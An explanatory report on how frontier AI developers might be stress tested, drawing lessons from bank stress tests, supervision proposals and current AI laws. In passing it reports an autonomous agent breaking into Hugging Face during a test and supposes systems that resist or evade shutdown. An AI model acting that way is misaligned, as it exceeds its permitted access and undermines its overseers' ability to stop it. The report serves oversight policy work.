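# Stress testing frontier AI developers with hypothetical scenarios when the incident record is short

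## What a stress test of an AI developer would be, and who could require one

A stress test assesses how a firm or system would fare under a specified adverse scenario. The best-known stress tests are of banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks in the United States, the euro area and Britain began to ask their largest banks how much money they would lose in a deep recession, and to act on the answers. Since 2025, several writers have proposed similar tests for frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

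Bank stress testing does not carry over easily to AI developers. An official designing a recession scenario for a bank can draw on many earlier recessions to decide how far house prices should fall. Frontier AI developers have a short history and few recorded incidents, and their models change within months. Whoever writes a scenario for them has to imagine much of it, and it is an open question how much anyone can learn from such a test.

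### Terms

A historical scenario applies a past event, or a shock of the same measured size, to present conditions. A stress test of a bank might apply the fall in American house prices from 2007 to 2009 to the mortgages the bank holds today. A stress test of an AI developer other than OpenAI might examine whether the developer's present controls would have stopped the breach of July 2026, in which an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test.

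A hypothetical scenario describes an event that has not happened but could. For example, a thief might copy the weights of a company's strongest model and alter them so that the model no longer refuses requests. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model.

A hybrid scenario combines an invented story with some magnitudes from past events. A supervisor might imagine criminals using a model to write self-spreading malware, which would be a case of misuse, meaning that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The supervisor could then take the number of infected machines from the 2017 WannaCry outbreak, which reached more than 200,000 computers. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses a related method, but it borrows kinds of behaviour from the record, whereas a bank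 supervisor would borrow magnitudes. It extends patterns of behaviour documented in earlier studies to new settings in which models act as agents, producing 20 scenarios with 20 variants each.

A reverse stress test starts from a failure and works back to the events that would cause it. For example, testers might suppose that a company's staff cannot stop one of its AI agents from attacking other people's computers, then work out which alarms must have failed to go off and who must have been unreachable.

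The pass mark is the level a firm must still meet after the stress. A large American bank must still have common equity, roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, worth at least 4.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. AI developers have no agreed equivalent. A supervisor could require a company to stop every running copy of a model within an hour, but would struggle to justify choosing an hour rather than a day. A first test of a developer might therefore be an exploratory exercise, which supervisors run to learn about a risk, with no pass or fail.

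A supervisor is a public official or body, such as the Federal Reserve for American banks, that can demand non-public information from a firm and has discretion to act on it. A private auditor hired by the company is not a supervisor, no matter how good its access is.

### Three tests with one name

People use "AI stress test" for at least three different exercises. This report covers the kind that tests a developer's staff, its response to trouble and its safeguards, which are the technical or organisational measures that prevent, detect or limit harm from a model. In one scenario, the security team might learn on a Saturday night that a customer is using a model against hospital networks. The testers would want to know how long the developer takes to cut the customer off, who has the authority to do it, and whether the same person can come back an hour later under another name.

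Researchers also stress test models and the methods for keeping them under control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a way to do this. Testers take the argument that a safety method works, find a property the argument depends on, and search for situations, including worst cases, in which that property fails. A counterexample shows that the method has a weakness. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the method works, because there may be an attack nobody thought of. The same is true of tests of companies. Model tests can indicate to a supervisor what an attacker in a scenario could get out of a model, but not whether anyone at the company was watching for the attack.

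The remaining use of the phrase concerns banks and other firms that are exposed to AI. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the British Parliament urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests, so that firms could prepare for market shocks triggered by automated systems. By April the Bank was testing whether AI systems might sell together and deepen a market fall, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In these exercises the supervisor examines the bank and treats the AI developer as part of the bank's environment. They are still useful evidence because they show officials writing scenarios about AI with very little history to go on.

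### The proposals

Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, argues for supervision in general, of which stress tests would be one tool. In his account, supervision combines two powers. Officials can obtain information outside the ordinary process of investigation by reading internal documents, observing meetings and interviewing employees at every level. They can also choose how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a product and, in extreme cases, revoking a licence. The law would prohibit a company from training a model above some threshold of computing power unless it submitted to supervision.

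His main reason is that many of the most serious risks are still speculative, so a legislature that wrote detailed rules now would probably write the wrong ones. Officials who are already close to the companies can wait and act once evidence appears. A stress test needs both of the powers he describes, because a scenario about stolen weights will be poor if its author does not know which employees can access the weights, and a bad result changes little unless someone can require the company to fix the problem.

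Michael Bennett accepts this model and argues that supervision should also be continuous and dedicated. By continuous he means that officials should receive information all the time, not only when a company releases a new model, and should also conduct deeper examinations. He thinks the gravest dangers may arise before release, while a company is using its newest model internally to do AI research. By dedicated he means that a team of officials should get to know one company well. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such teams are expensive, and Bennett thinks they are affordable for AI only because so few companies, perhaps three to six in the United States, work at the frontier.

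After the 2008 financial crisis, critics complained that examiners who each knew one bank in detail had missed risks that spread from one bank to another. Stress tests that put the same scenario to every bank were part of the response. Bennett considers the equivalent risk in AI, from interactions between different companies' agents, too speculative to plan for yet. A common scenario would still have a more modest use, because it would let examiners compare companies' response times. A team that knows only one company can't easily tell whether its response time is good or bad.

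The most specific proposal comes from Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook and non-resident fellow at the Brookings Institution, in the Financial Times of September 2026. He was responding to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had offered outside experts permanent desks and near-complete access inside his company. Hughes wants the people at those desks to be public supervisors from a new AI oversight office, who would run stress tests. In his scenarios, AI systems have gained control of electricity grids, payment systems or transport. Each company would have to demonstrate, without seeing the scenarios in advance, that its employees could override the system by hand or shut it down.

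Hughes would keep the scenario secret so that companies can't rehearse their answers. He presents this as the Federal Reserve's practice, which is only partly right. The Federal Reserve publishes its scenarios before it announces results, though it long withheld the models that turn a scenario into losses. His test would therefore be more secretive than the Federal Reserve's. A decent argument for the added secrecy is that a bank's losses depend mostly on loans it has already made, while an AI developer that knows the scenario can simply make sure the right people are available that night.

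It is less clear what a successful shutdown in a drill would establish. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that no red button exists because a company can switch off individual servers, but a strong AI system runs across many computers. Companies are therefore experimenting with layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off their resources. Researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A drill can show that staff know the procedure, have the authority to use it and can reach the right machines in time. But if the "rogue" system in the drill is an ordinary model that is only simulating resistance, the drill provides almost no evidence about whether staff could stop a system that really resists. Hughes's test would be worth running just to find organisational failures,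 but a pass would not settle the question he cares most about.

### Objections

Supervisors may come to see things as the companies do. Wills thinks this danger is acute where companies know more and pay far better than the government. In a stress test, the bias would be easy to miss, because a sympathetic official would write a scenario that the company can survive. Bank supervisors already reduce this risk by rotating examiners, making them wait before taking a job with a firm they supervised, and examining one issue across several firms at once. American rules let a chief examiner stay with one large national bank for up to five years. Hughes would lower the limit to three years for AI because the field moves quickly.

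These measures deal with officials who grow too close to one company, but they do less about a bias that can affect the whole exercise. A paper from the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) uses the Bank of England's 2021 stress test to argue that modelling assumptions and institutional incentives push such tests towards optimism. Authorities like to reassure, and the test ends up as an implicit certificate. The paper recommends more exploratory work, including reverse stress tests. In tests of AI developers, this optimism seems a more serious worry than bribery or the revolving door. A company that has "passed" a government test will advertise the fact, and the public has no measure like a bank's capital ratio to judge what the pass was worth.

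Discretion brings a different problem, because officials who can decide what to ask and how to respond can also act arbitrarily, and companies may not know how to comply. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation can reach the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of discretion, and supervision could work. He holds that frontier AI meets all three conditions. Someone who believes that liability or published rules would be enough will deny that it meets the first, and who is right then depends on how well those alternatives cope with fast change.

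Keeping the scenario from the company until the test strengthens the complaint about discretion, because the company could fail a test whose content it had no chance to dispute. A supervisor could weaken that complaint by publishing the standard (what must stop, and how fast) before the test and the scenario afterwards.

An agency that holds companies' secrets is a target for spies and thieves. Wills asks for robust protection against leaks and attacks, and Bennett suggests that officials examine model weights at the company's offices and take no copies away. That protects the weights but not the test results, which would record the order in which a company's defences failed. A bank can publish its post-stress capital ratio without helping thieves, but a developer's results would have to stay largely confidential, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a supervisor has become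 too lenient.

Wills concludes that none of these objections defeats the case for supervision, and that its success depends on the agency's design and staff. That is reasonable for supervision in general, but for stress tests, addressing some of the objections makes others worse. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to rehearse for the test and for thieves to steal the results, but it also removes the easiest check on capture and arbitrariness.

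### What the law asks at the start of December 2026

No law or bill in the table below expressly requires a public supervisor to write a scenario and test a developer against it. Most leave risk analysis to the developer and differ mainly in who checks it.

| Measure | Status | Who writes the scenario | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Commission can enforce since August 2026 | The developer | More mitigation, or no release; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and impose fines |
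| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In effect since January 2026 | The developer, if it uses one in its safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation, including breach of its own framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | In effect from January 2027 | The developer, if it uses one in its safety framework | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
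| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | The developer, if it uses one; an outsider audits compliance | An adverse finding by the auditor |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as introduced | Bill | The developer, or a licensed private assessor | Fines; a temporary federal order if catastrophe is imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Bill | Nobody; companies must keep the ability to shut down | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
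| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | The developer; registered outsiders review its work | The Commerce Department can ask a judge to halt the model |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The developer | No legal penalty |

The European Union comes closest to requiring scenarios. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter agree to develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify (Measure 2.2). Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company then builds on the scenarios to model each risk with state-of-the-art methods (Measure 3.3) and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be (Measure 3.4). It compares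 the result with acceptance criteria it has set. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it or withhold the model.

So a signatory writes the scenario, the estimate and the pass mark, though it must justify them in a report to the Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the powers of a supervisor. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, require mitigation, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But its power of evaluation concerns models, so it would be an awkward basis for a drill of a company's night shift.

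American law requires less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does had become law. In California, large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York will impose similar duties, overseen by an office within its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Illinois adds annual independent compliance audits, according to *United States*, Jonathan Tam's survey of the new rules. These audits check whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass easily.

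The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in July 2026 with other members of both parties. It would cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties would fall on those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, these companies would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed private assessor with access to unredacted records at any time. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one. The company would have a right to a hearing and court review.

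The bill divides Wills's two powers between the private assessor, who would have the fullest information, and the Secretary, who could stop a model, but only in an emergency. Hughes objects that companies would hire their own assessors, as banks and other issuers paid the credit rating agencies before 2008, and that no public supervisor would be stationed inside the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examined a different framework that also relied on private assessors, suggested that with about five frontier companies, a government-run assessment could be faster as well as more independent.

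Scenario tests could still become part of licensing. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require an applicant for a licence to submit a plan of the benchmarks and methods it intends to use. It could lose the licence if changes in technology made those methods obsolete. An applicant could propose an unseen shutdown drill, and the official who grants licences could come to expect one. The pass mark would remain vague, because the bill requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk without giving assessors a number to apply.

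The bill defines catastrophe through a hypothetical scenario, a foreseeable risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no incident the leading companies have disclosed has caused deaths or damage on that scale. Anthropic's draft, which the paper discusses, uses similar thresholds but would give the government less room to act, since the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington.

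The AI Kill Switch Act is closer to Hughes's concern. Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and could order a shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a mismatch between the bill's scope and the breach. A covered incident must occur outside structured testing, and covered systems are those a company offers to others, but the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

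Neither bill had become law by the start of December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027, with Donald Trump still president. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override state laws only where they are weaker, and would add disclosure and audit duties for companies whose AI systems help to build new models. Lieu is drafting his own testing and audit bill.

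For now the federal government relies on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to an Associated Press report that month. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece calling for licensing and a legal power to halt models, dismisses the accord as self-regulation. That criticism is fair about enforcement, because nobody can compel a company to act on what the auditor finds. An outside auditor could still be a real improvement at a company that had none.

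No supervisor is publicly known to run scenario tests of AI developers yet. The European Commission can read and challenge the scenarios that developers write for themselves, government institutes test models, and the Bank of England has put AI scenarios to the financial sector. Bank supervisors have the longest experience of writing such scenarios and deciding how severe to make them.

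## How bank supervisors combine past crises with invented ones

In a bank stress test, officials list the risks that worry them, write a scenario in which the economy goes wrong, choose the size of each shock, and run models to estimate the resulting losses. They then compare the capital the bank would have left with the minimum needed to pass, and use the result to set how much capital it must hold. The Federal Reserve's annual test is the easiest to follow because the Fed has published a lot about how it writes its scenarios.

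### Writing the scenario

Supervisors begin by looking for vulnerabilities, such as a type of loan that has grown unusually fast or a market where prices look too high. They use past crises to decide where to look, since many began with heavy lending against overpriced property. But they have no formula for choosing which vulnerabilities to focus on, so they may test for the wrong ones.

The Federal Reserve bases the story of its stress scenario mainly on history. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that the "severely adverse" scenario reflects the typical American recession since the Second World War. Unemployment rises, incomes and output shrink, and inflation and interest rates fall. Officials set the path of unemployment first, then choose consistent paths for other measures of economic activity, so their choice for unemployment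 affects most of the scenario.

Since 2013 the Federal Reserve has had a rule for how far unemployment should rise in its severe scenario. Unemployment rose by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points in severe post-war recessions, and the Federal Reserve aimed for a rise in that range over six to eight quarters. If that would leave unemployment in the scenario below 10 per cent, officials would in most cases set a larger rise so that it reached at least that level. In 2019 the Federal Reserve's *Amendments to Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* clarified that the rise could be less than 4 points in certain economic conditions.

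Recently the 10 per cent floor on peak unemployment has mattered more than the 3-to-5-point range for the rise in unemployment. The Federal Reserve's scenarios raised unemployment to 10 per cent in both 2025 and 2026, by nearly 5.9 and nearly 5.5 points respectively (Federal Reserve, 2025, 2026). Both rises exceed the range because unemployment started low, at a little over 4 per cent in the first scenario and about 4.5 per cent in the second. The floor therefore makes the shock largest when the economy is healthy, which is also when banks can most easily raise capital. The range is based on history, but the floor is a policy choice, although 10 per cent was also the peak after the 2008 crisis.

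The 2019 amendments added a similar guide for house prices to limit procyclicality, the tendency of a test to be lenient in booms and harsh in slumps. Under the guide, house prices fall until their ratio to disposable income per person has dropped by at least 25 per cent, or to its lowest level after the 2008 crisis if that is lower. A housing boom therefore leads to a steeper fall in the next scenario. In the 2026 scenario, house prices fell by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices by 39 per cent.

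A scenario with only the usual features of a recession would miss anything new. The policy therefore allows officials to add "salient risks", features of current markets that pose a higher-than-normal danger to banks. For instance, if offices are empty because people work from home, officials can make office prices fall further than in an ordinary recession. Officials have the most freedom to invent when they add these risks, but they also have the least help from past data in deciding how large the shock should be.

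Banks with large trading operations also face a global market shock, a sudden change in the prices of assets such as shares, bonds and commodities. The first versions replayed price movements from the second half of 2008. For the 2012 test, the Federal Reserve created a hybrid scenario by combining those movements with an invented deterioration in European government debt, which many investors feared at the time but which had not fully happened.

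Banks that trade heavily or hold securities for clients must also assume that their largest counterparty, the firm whose default would cost them most, collapses during the market shock. The supervisor can identify that firm from each bank's own books. A supervisor of AI developers could likewise assume the failure of whichever supplier or safeguard a developer depends on most.

People disagree about how large the market shock should be, even with decades of daily prices to consult. According to a Federal Reserve staff memo, the final 2026 scenario has smaller shocks to certain securities and commodities than the draft. The Federal Reserve said it wanted to treat similar exposures consistently and make the shock more plausible.

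### From the scenario to a capital requirement

The next step is to estimate losses. For many loans, the estimated loss is the amount lent multiplied by the share of loans that default and by the share of each defaulted loan that the bank fails to recover. Analysts use past loan records to estimate how both shares change when unemployment rises or property prices fall. They have to decide which years to include and whether today's borrowers will behave like those in the records.

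An invented bank has $80 billion in mortgages, $50 billion in business loans and some trading positions. Regulators weight assets by risk. If mortgages count at half their value, business loans at full value and the remaining assets at $10 billion, the bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. It starts with $12 billion of common equity, or 12 per cent of risk-weighted assets. The calculations below ignore tax and keep risk-weighted assets constant.

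| Item | Calculation | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | | 12.0 |
| Income after running costs, before losses | | +3.0 |
| Mortgage losses | 80 × 5% default × 35% unrecovered | −1.4 |
| Business loan losses | 50 × 16% default × 50% unrecovered | −4.0 |
| Trading losses from the market shock | | −1.6 |
| Capital at the lowest point | | 8.0 |

The general formula is:

Capital ratio after stress = (starting capital + income − losses) ÷ risk-weighted assets

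Here that gives 8 ÷ 100, or 8 per cent. The minimum is 4.5 per cent, so the bank passes.

Until 2020 the Federal Reserve could object to a bank's capital plan if its test results were too weak. It then replaced that quantitative objection with the stress capital buffer, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) recounts. The buffer equals the fall in the capital ratio during the test plus four quarters of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets, with a minimum of 2.5 per cent. The invented bank's ratio falls by 4 percentage points. If it plans to pay $0.6 billion in dividends, its buffer is 4.6 per cent, and it must keep a capital ratio of 9.1 per cent in normal times to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses. The largest banks face further surcharges.

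The test therefore affects a bank's capital requirement even when the bank passes. Suppose analysts decide that 20 per cent of business loans would default, not 16 per cent. Projected losses rise by $1 billion and the bank still passes easily, but its requirement rises to 10.1 per cent. Because of one judgement about borrowers, the bank must hold another $1 billion of capital that it might have used to lend more or pay shareholders, which helps explain why banks argue about the models.

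In its June 2026 stress test, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected $708 billion in loan losses across 32 banks, including roughly $200 billion on credit cards. All the banks stayed above the minimum capital ratio, and their combined ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points because income absorbed most of the losses. Interest rates fell less than in the previous year's scenario, which increased the banks' interest income but reduced the gains on their bonds. A scenario can therefore be harsher in one respect and gentler in another, so unemployment alone is not enough to rank scenarios by severity.

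The Federal Reserve reports that the banks it tests have more than doubled their common equity ratios since 2009 and added over $1 trillion of common equity. It credits both stress tests and stronger capital rules. The two were introduced at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the increase how much each contributed.

### The British alternative

The Bank of England also tests large banks against a severe recession, but it relies more on judgement and has no published rule like the American one for unemployment. Its officials assess how much risk has built up in credit and property markets, in Britain and abroad, and generally choose a harsher scenario when they think risk has grown. Like the American floor, this is meant to make the test harsher in a boom, but it depends on officials recognising the boom while it is happening.

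Supervisors can also imagine quite different crises. The Bank of England's 2025 scenario was a global supply shock that pushed up inflation. In it, the Bank's interest rate rose to 8 per cent, British unemployment reached 8.5 per cent and house prices fell by 28 per cent. In the American scenario, interest rates usually fall, as they did in most past recessions. A bank with many long-term bonds could do well in that scenario and badly in the British one, because bonds lose value when interest rates rise. Such losses helped destroy Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

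British banks run the scenario through their own models, and officials challenge the results. The Federal Reserve uses its own models for the results that set capital requirements. This treats all banks alike and gives them less chance to make their results look better than they should, but it requires a supervisor who can model the whole industry. No public body could yet do that for AI developers, so a first test of them would probably be closer to the British approach, with the company working out the consequences and officials challenging its analysis.

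British officials use the test results when they set capital buffers, but they don't follow a formula like the American one. Most other supervisors who impose extra capital after a stress test also combine a formal process with judgement, according to the Basel Committee's *Supervisory and bank stress testing* (2017), a survey of 54 banks and of 31 authorities in 23 countries. The Basel Committee is a group of banking supervisors and central banks that agree on common standards.

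### Lessons from the tests that failed before 2008

Banks ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis. In principles published in May 2009, the Basel Committee explained why those tests had given so little warning. The shocks were too mild and too short, and banks underestimated how far different markets would fall together. Even "severe" scenarios typically produced losses no larger than one quarter's earnings.

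Part of the problem was that banks had estimated their models on data from a long calm period. The models therefore showed little danger, and the statistical relationships in the data broke down once the crisis began. Risk managers who proposed extreme scenarios also struggled to win support from senior executives, who often considered them implausible. Letting AI developers write their own scenarios raises the same concern, because a developer that has had few serious incidents could also dismiss a severe scenario as implausible.

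To remedy this, the Committee recommended a range of scenarios, including forward-looking ones and some severe enough to threaten the bank's survival. It also recommended reverse stress tests, which start from a bank's failure and work back to possible causes, to uncover hidden risks. For the invented bank, failure means capital below $4.5 billion. If everything else in the table stays the same, business loan losses would have to reach $7.5 billion, which requires 30 per cent of those loans to default. The testers then look for something that could cause that many defaults, perhaps the collapse of a single industry to which the bank has lent too much. They may find that such an event is far more likely than a recession bad enough to produce the same loss.

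The Basel Committee's *Stress testing principles* (2018) replaced the 2009 text. The Committee kept them general so that they would suit different countries and remain relevant as methods changed, but this means a supervisor can follow them and still write a poor scenario. They call for scenarios that capture the important risks and are severe enough to be a meaningful test. They don't specify a mix of historical and hypothetical events.

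Most banks combine past crises with invented ones. The banks in the 2017 survey most often took their scenarios from historical experience and expert judgement, followed by supervisors' scenarios and statistical methods. Two-thirds also ran reverse tests to complement ordinary ones. In 2026 the European Central Bank used a reverse test for geopolitical risk, for which historical data are thin. The survey is good evidence of what banks did, but it did not measure which scenarios gave better warnings.

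### One scenario or several

About four in ten of the supervisors in the survey used a single adverse scenario, three in ten used two, and the rest used more. A single scenario takes fewer resources to run and makes banks easy to compare. But banks then know exactly which recession to prepare for, and the test may miss a weakness that a different recession would expose.

Supervisors who use several scenarios must decide how to combine the results. The Federal Reserve adopted two methods in September 2026. Its new rules add a second global market shock each year, and for each trading bank it will count whichever shock causes the larger loss. Starting in 2028, it will also average a bank's results over the two most recent annual tests, if the bank took part in both.

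Counting the worse result makes it harder for a bank to avoid a higher requirement by being strong in only one kind of crisis. Averaging over time makes requirements steadier but slower to respond. If the invented bank's ratio fell by 3 points in last year's test and 4 points in this year's, its buffer would use 3.5 points, so half of the deterioration would not count until next year. That delay may be acceptable for a loan book that changes gradually, but it would be strange to apply it to an AI developer, whose current model may have little in common with last year's.

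### Secrecy and disclosure

Before its recent reforms, the Federal Reserve gave banks the scenario by 15 February each year but described its loss models only in general terms. A bank therefore knew how bad the hypothetical recession would be but could not calculate exactly its losses in the test.

The argument for keeping the model secret is that banks would otherwise optimise for it. Suppose the model underestimates losses on loans to restaurants. A bank that knows this can lend more to restaurants and lower its measured risk while its real risk increases. If many banks do the same, publishing the model will have helped to make the banking system weaker, because the banks will hold similar loans and suffer losses together.

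The argument against secrecy is that models contain mistakes, and banks cannot point them out if they cannot see the models. This mattered more after 2020, when stress test results began to feed directly into capital requirements. In 2024 the Federal Reserve lowered Goldman Sachs's capital buffer from 6.4 to 6.2 per cent after the bank asked it to reconsider the treatment of certain expenses, a small correction that showed a bank's objection could be right. Banking groups sued in December 2024 over how the Federal Reserve made its models and scenarios. Michelle Bowman, now its vice chair for supervision, later said she was disappointed that the Federal Reserve had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable, as quoted in *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

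In October 2025 the Federal Reserve asked for public comment on its models, its framework for designing scenarios and the 2026 scenario (Federal Reserve, 2025). It then froze banks' buffers until 2027 to correct deficiencies in the models before using them to set new requirements. The Board adopted the final rules in September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve will now invite comment every year on the scenarios and any material changes to the models. On 3 December the banking groups told the court that they were dropping their lawsuit over the stress tests (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

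The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the year-to-year volatility of requirements without materially changing the total capital that banks must hold. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against them, argued that they would significantly weaken the test and leave it without credibility, according to TNOnline's Brazilian news report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Both could be right, because requirements could stay the same at first while banks gradually move towards whatever produces the lowest requirements under the models. This would become clear only after years or in a crisis.

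Disclosure also attracts one-sided criticism. The first public consultation on a scenario drew only five comments, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. A bank has a strong financial reason to report a model that overstates its losses and almost none to report one that understates them. Open consultation is therefore likely to fix overstatements faster, unless the supervisor pays its own staff or independent researchers to look for understatements.

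Timing can partly solve this problem. In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed moving the date of the balance sheets it tests from 31 December to 30 September. If it records a bank's loans before publishing the scenario, the bank cannot rearrange them in response, at least for that year. A supervisor of AI developers could likewise record staff rotas, access rights and safeguard settings before announcing a test. This would not work for the live drill that Hughes proposes.

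Supervisors also disagree about whether to publish results. In the Basel survey, a sizeable minority published none, and very few disclosed the results of individual banks. Disclosure can restore confidence during a crisis, as it did with the American test of 2009, but it may also lead managers to spend time on public relations instead of fixing the weakness.

### What the method takes for granted

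Bank supervisors have decades of records on loan defaults and on how much lenders recovered, so their loss models draw on millions of loans. The United States has had only about a dozen recessions since 1945, and only a few were severe, so supervisors have a handful of cases on which to base their scenarios. An AI supervisor would lack both kinds of record and, with no equivalent of the default rate, would have to guess how often a safeguard would fail.

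The calculation also needs a common unit that stays the same over time. A dollar lost on a mortgage can be added to a dollar lost on bonds, and both will mean much the same next year. Nobody knows how to add a stolen copy of a model to a two-hour delay in shutting down an agent. Past measurements also go out of date when a new model can do things the old one could not, or when a developer changes its safeguards.

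A bank passes a stress test by having enough capital, which can absorb losses from any cause. If supervisors test for a property crash and a pandemic arrives instead, the capital that banks built up for the crash will still help, so the test is useful even if the scenario was badly chosen. An AI developer's defences are much more specialised. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not stop an employee from copying the model's weights, so a supervisor who tests for the wrong event may leave the developer no better prepared for the one that happens.

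## What a scenario can show without known frequencies

A bank can fail a stress test even if nobody knows how likely the scenario is. The Federal Reserve's test estimates how much money a bank would lose if a particular recession happened. A scenario and a decent model of the bank are enough for that estimate. Claiming that such a recession happens once in thirty years would take other evidence, such as a long record of recessions.

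A drill at an AI developer might show that staff would need three hours to stop an agent that starts attacking other companies on a Saturday night. The supervisor would not learn from the drill how likely such an attack is.

In *How to Escape the Statistical Purgatory of Stress Testing* (2015), the finance researcher Riccardo Rebonato takes up an older complaint that stress tests produce loss figures without any way to tell whether to worry about them. He thinks a test is useful only if people can estimate the likelihood of the stress to at least an order of magnitude. That seems too strict. If a drill reveals that only one engineer can stop an AI agent, the company should give a second engineer access even if it can't estimate how likely the scenario is, because this takes almost no effort.

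Probability matters more when the remedy is expensive. Suppose a night security team costs $5 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of damage in the scenario. The team is worth paying for if the scenario is more than 0.5 per cent likely each year. The supervisor only needs to know whether the probability is above that threshold.

More sophisticated modelling does not show how likely a scenario is. In *Forward-Looking Stress Testing Under Macro Scenarios*, Vadrevu (2026) simulates the collapse of an AI bubble in which American shares fall by 45 per cent, a figure the author chose. Because there are no real outcomes to compare the results with, Vadrevu checks whether the calculation stays numerically stable. This check can show that a model breaks down under extreme inputs, but not whether 45 per cent was a reasonable choice.

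### What a clean record can show

People often argue that a catastrophe must be unlikely because none has happened yet. The strength of this argument can be calculated. If every developer has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe each year, independent of other years and other developers, then the chance of seeing no catastrophe in n developer-years is (1 − p)ⁿ, where a developer-year is one company operating for one year.

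The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Developer-years without a catastrophe | Upper bound on the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Ten years without an incident are compatible with a yearly rate of 26 per cent and also with a rate of one in a million, so the bound is not an estimate of the risk. The bound also does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being lower, because that claim would require a prior judgement about which rates are likely.

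Even a hundred developer-years without a catastrophe would be weak reassurance. If the true annual rate were at the 3 per cent bound, the chance of at least one catastrophe among five developers over ten years would be 78 per cent. To bring the bound below 0.5 per cent, the rate at which the night security team stops being worth its cost, a supervisor would need about 600 developer-years without a catastrophe, which would take five developers 120 years.

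The assumption of independence also makes the record look longer than it is. Frontier developers use similar training methods and buy chips from the same suppliers, so a flaw in one company's models may exist in the others' too. If five companies always failed together, a hundred developer-years would contain only twenty independent years, and the bound would rise from 3 to 14 per cent.

### When the technology changes every year

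The formula also assumes that p stays the same each year. This might be reasonable for a dam, but a developer's models and safeguards change within months. If the yearly probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A clean record limits only this product, so the risk in the latest year could be very large if the risk in earlier years was tiny.

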